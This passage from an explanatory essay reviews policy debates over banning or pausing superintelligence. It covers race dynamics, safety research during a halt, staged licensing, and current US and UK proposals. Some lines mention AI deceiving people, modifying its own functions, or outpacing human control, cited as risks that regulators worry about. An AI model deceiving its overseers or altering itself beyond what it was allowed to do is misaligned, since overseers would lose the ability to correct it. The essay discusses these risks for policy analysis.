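If safety research requires building parts of a superintelligence, Ball expects governments to let one approved group do it, which would give that group a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology. He fears tyranny more than losing a race with China. He thinks licensing would increase the chance of a society in which a few people control AI, a protected middle class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else has little power.

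Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a good reply if the ban has no exceptions, since nobody would be allowed to build a superintelligence to monopolise, but it is weaker if the ban is eventually lifted. One of their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions is creating a globally monitored development project, which might be the monopoly that Ball fears. They would at least have years to design safeguards for it.

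Exempting national security work from a halt would be even worse. Bostrom warns that it could move AI development from companies to armed forces, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight.

### Rivals who don't stop

A country that stops alone may only fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between only the United States and China might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. In September 2026, President Trump again described AI as a race, telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

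Tegmark thinks this confuses two races. One is a race for economic and military power, which a country can win with AI tools it controls. The other, which he calls a "suicide race", is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He doubts that the Chinese Communist Party would let a company build something that could overthrow the party. Miotti also argues that no country has an interest in such a system.

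They are right only if both governments believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling superintelligence, and that the winner would dominate the world, has a strong reason to continue in secret. The other might do the same because it fears this, even if both would prefer that neither built it. The treaty's inspections are meant to remove that fear. A shared belief in the danger would also help, so better evidence about the risk could make a treaty easier to reach.

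Miotti is encouraged that no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Efforts to stop countries from building them have been less successful. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The world has survived those failures, but MIRI thinks a single country with an uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to destroy everyone.

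### Safety research during a halt

Ball told other commentators that he would have kept quiet if the Statement had called for never building superintelligence. He objected to a ban that would last until it was "proven safe", because he didn't see how safety research could continue under one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, was surprised, since he had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

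If this objection is right, a halt would make *g* smaller in the small model. Suppose research removes 5 percent of the risk each year when scientists can study ever stronger systems, but only 1 percent when they can't. With *c* at 1 percent, the risk above which waiting is worthwhile rises from 17 to 50 percent. A halt would still be worthwhile for someone who thinks the risk is 80 percent, but no longer for someone who thinks it is 30 percent.

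The treaty would leave researchers with today's models, and much of the work described in earlier sections used weaker ones. Scher and colleagues also reject the idea that stronger AI could do the safety research, making a short pause enough. A system weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem, and one that could solve it may not be trustworthy. They still have to show that research on today's models would progress steadily for decades, which nobody can yet know.

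Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms continue to improve while large training runs are illegal, developers could make a sudden and dangerous jump in capability as soon as governments lift the ban. The limits on algorithm research in Scher and colleagues' plan would reduce this danger but make the halt more intrusive.

### Options between a halt and none

A government could ban self-improving systems instead of superintelligence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention. It warns that faster progress could leave too little time to measure what systems can do and to test safety measures, though it adds that progress might also slow. Ball objects that every general technology helps improve itself. For example, people use computers to design better computers. Tegmark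 answers that people have always been part of that process and have kept it slow.

This ban would address the speed of progress directly, but the line is hard to draw because automation increases gradually. Anthropic estimates that AI leads 26 percent of the company's research and development (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). A company could easily evade a rule that applied only at 100 percent by keeping one person to approve everything. A lower limit would be arbitrary, but road speed limits are also arbitrary and still work.

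Under staged licensing, a developer could move to a stronger system only after showing that it could control the last one and predict the next. Bostrom thinks this could in theory be better than an outright ban, but that it would be difficult to write precise enough criteria. Ball is more worried about who would apply them. He said it wouldn't trouble him much if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, although he wouldn't support such a law. He fears that panels with a broader remit would block useful models to protect jobs, so limiting them to a short list of catastrophic harms would partly address his concern.

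The third option is to allow only narrow tools, as Yampolskiy suggests. Tegmark's examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars. He would rather use controllable tools for 20 years than rush to superintelligence in three. If such tools can deliver most of the medical benefits, waiting does less harm, and Bostrom's argument for hurrying is much weaker. But a strict version would also stop work on general assistants, which more than a billion people use and which are far from superintelligent.

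Companies and governments could also take smaller steps. A company ahead of its competitors could use part of its lead for extra safety work. Bostrom likes this because it needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but he notes that current leads are only a few months. If American and Chinese developers were equally advanced, their governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that the biggest data centres were idle. Neither step would give researchers decades more, but either could show whether cooperation works before anyone tries to agree on a longer halt.

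Timing matters for campaigners too. In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the pause didn't happen. Zvi writes that opponents have since used the letter to mock anyone who warns about AI. This fits Bostrom's concern that if calls for a pause go unheeded and no disaster follows, they can discredit later warnings.

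### Where policy stands

No government has banned superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban it permanently in the United States and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system. The bill would also ban "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or modifying the system's own functions. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

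Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of AI companies support the bill, but that it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risks, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach.

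In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September to prohibit superintelligence, but the government has chosen a different course. It wants an international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree with other countries when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims:

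- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham made the proposal after a warning from the government's AI Security Institute. Faisal quotes its letter as saying there are "no known methods" for ensuring that an AI model consistently does what its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the Institute also said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will work on more capable systems.

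The compact does not call for a halt, but its first aim could lead to one, because developers might be unable to continue if they had to demonstrate control before training a stronger system. They could continue if they only had to report what they knew about the risks. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of the proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.
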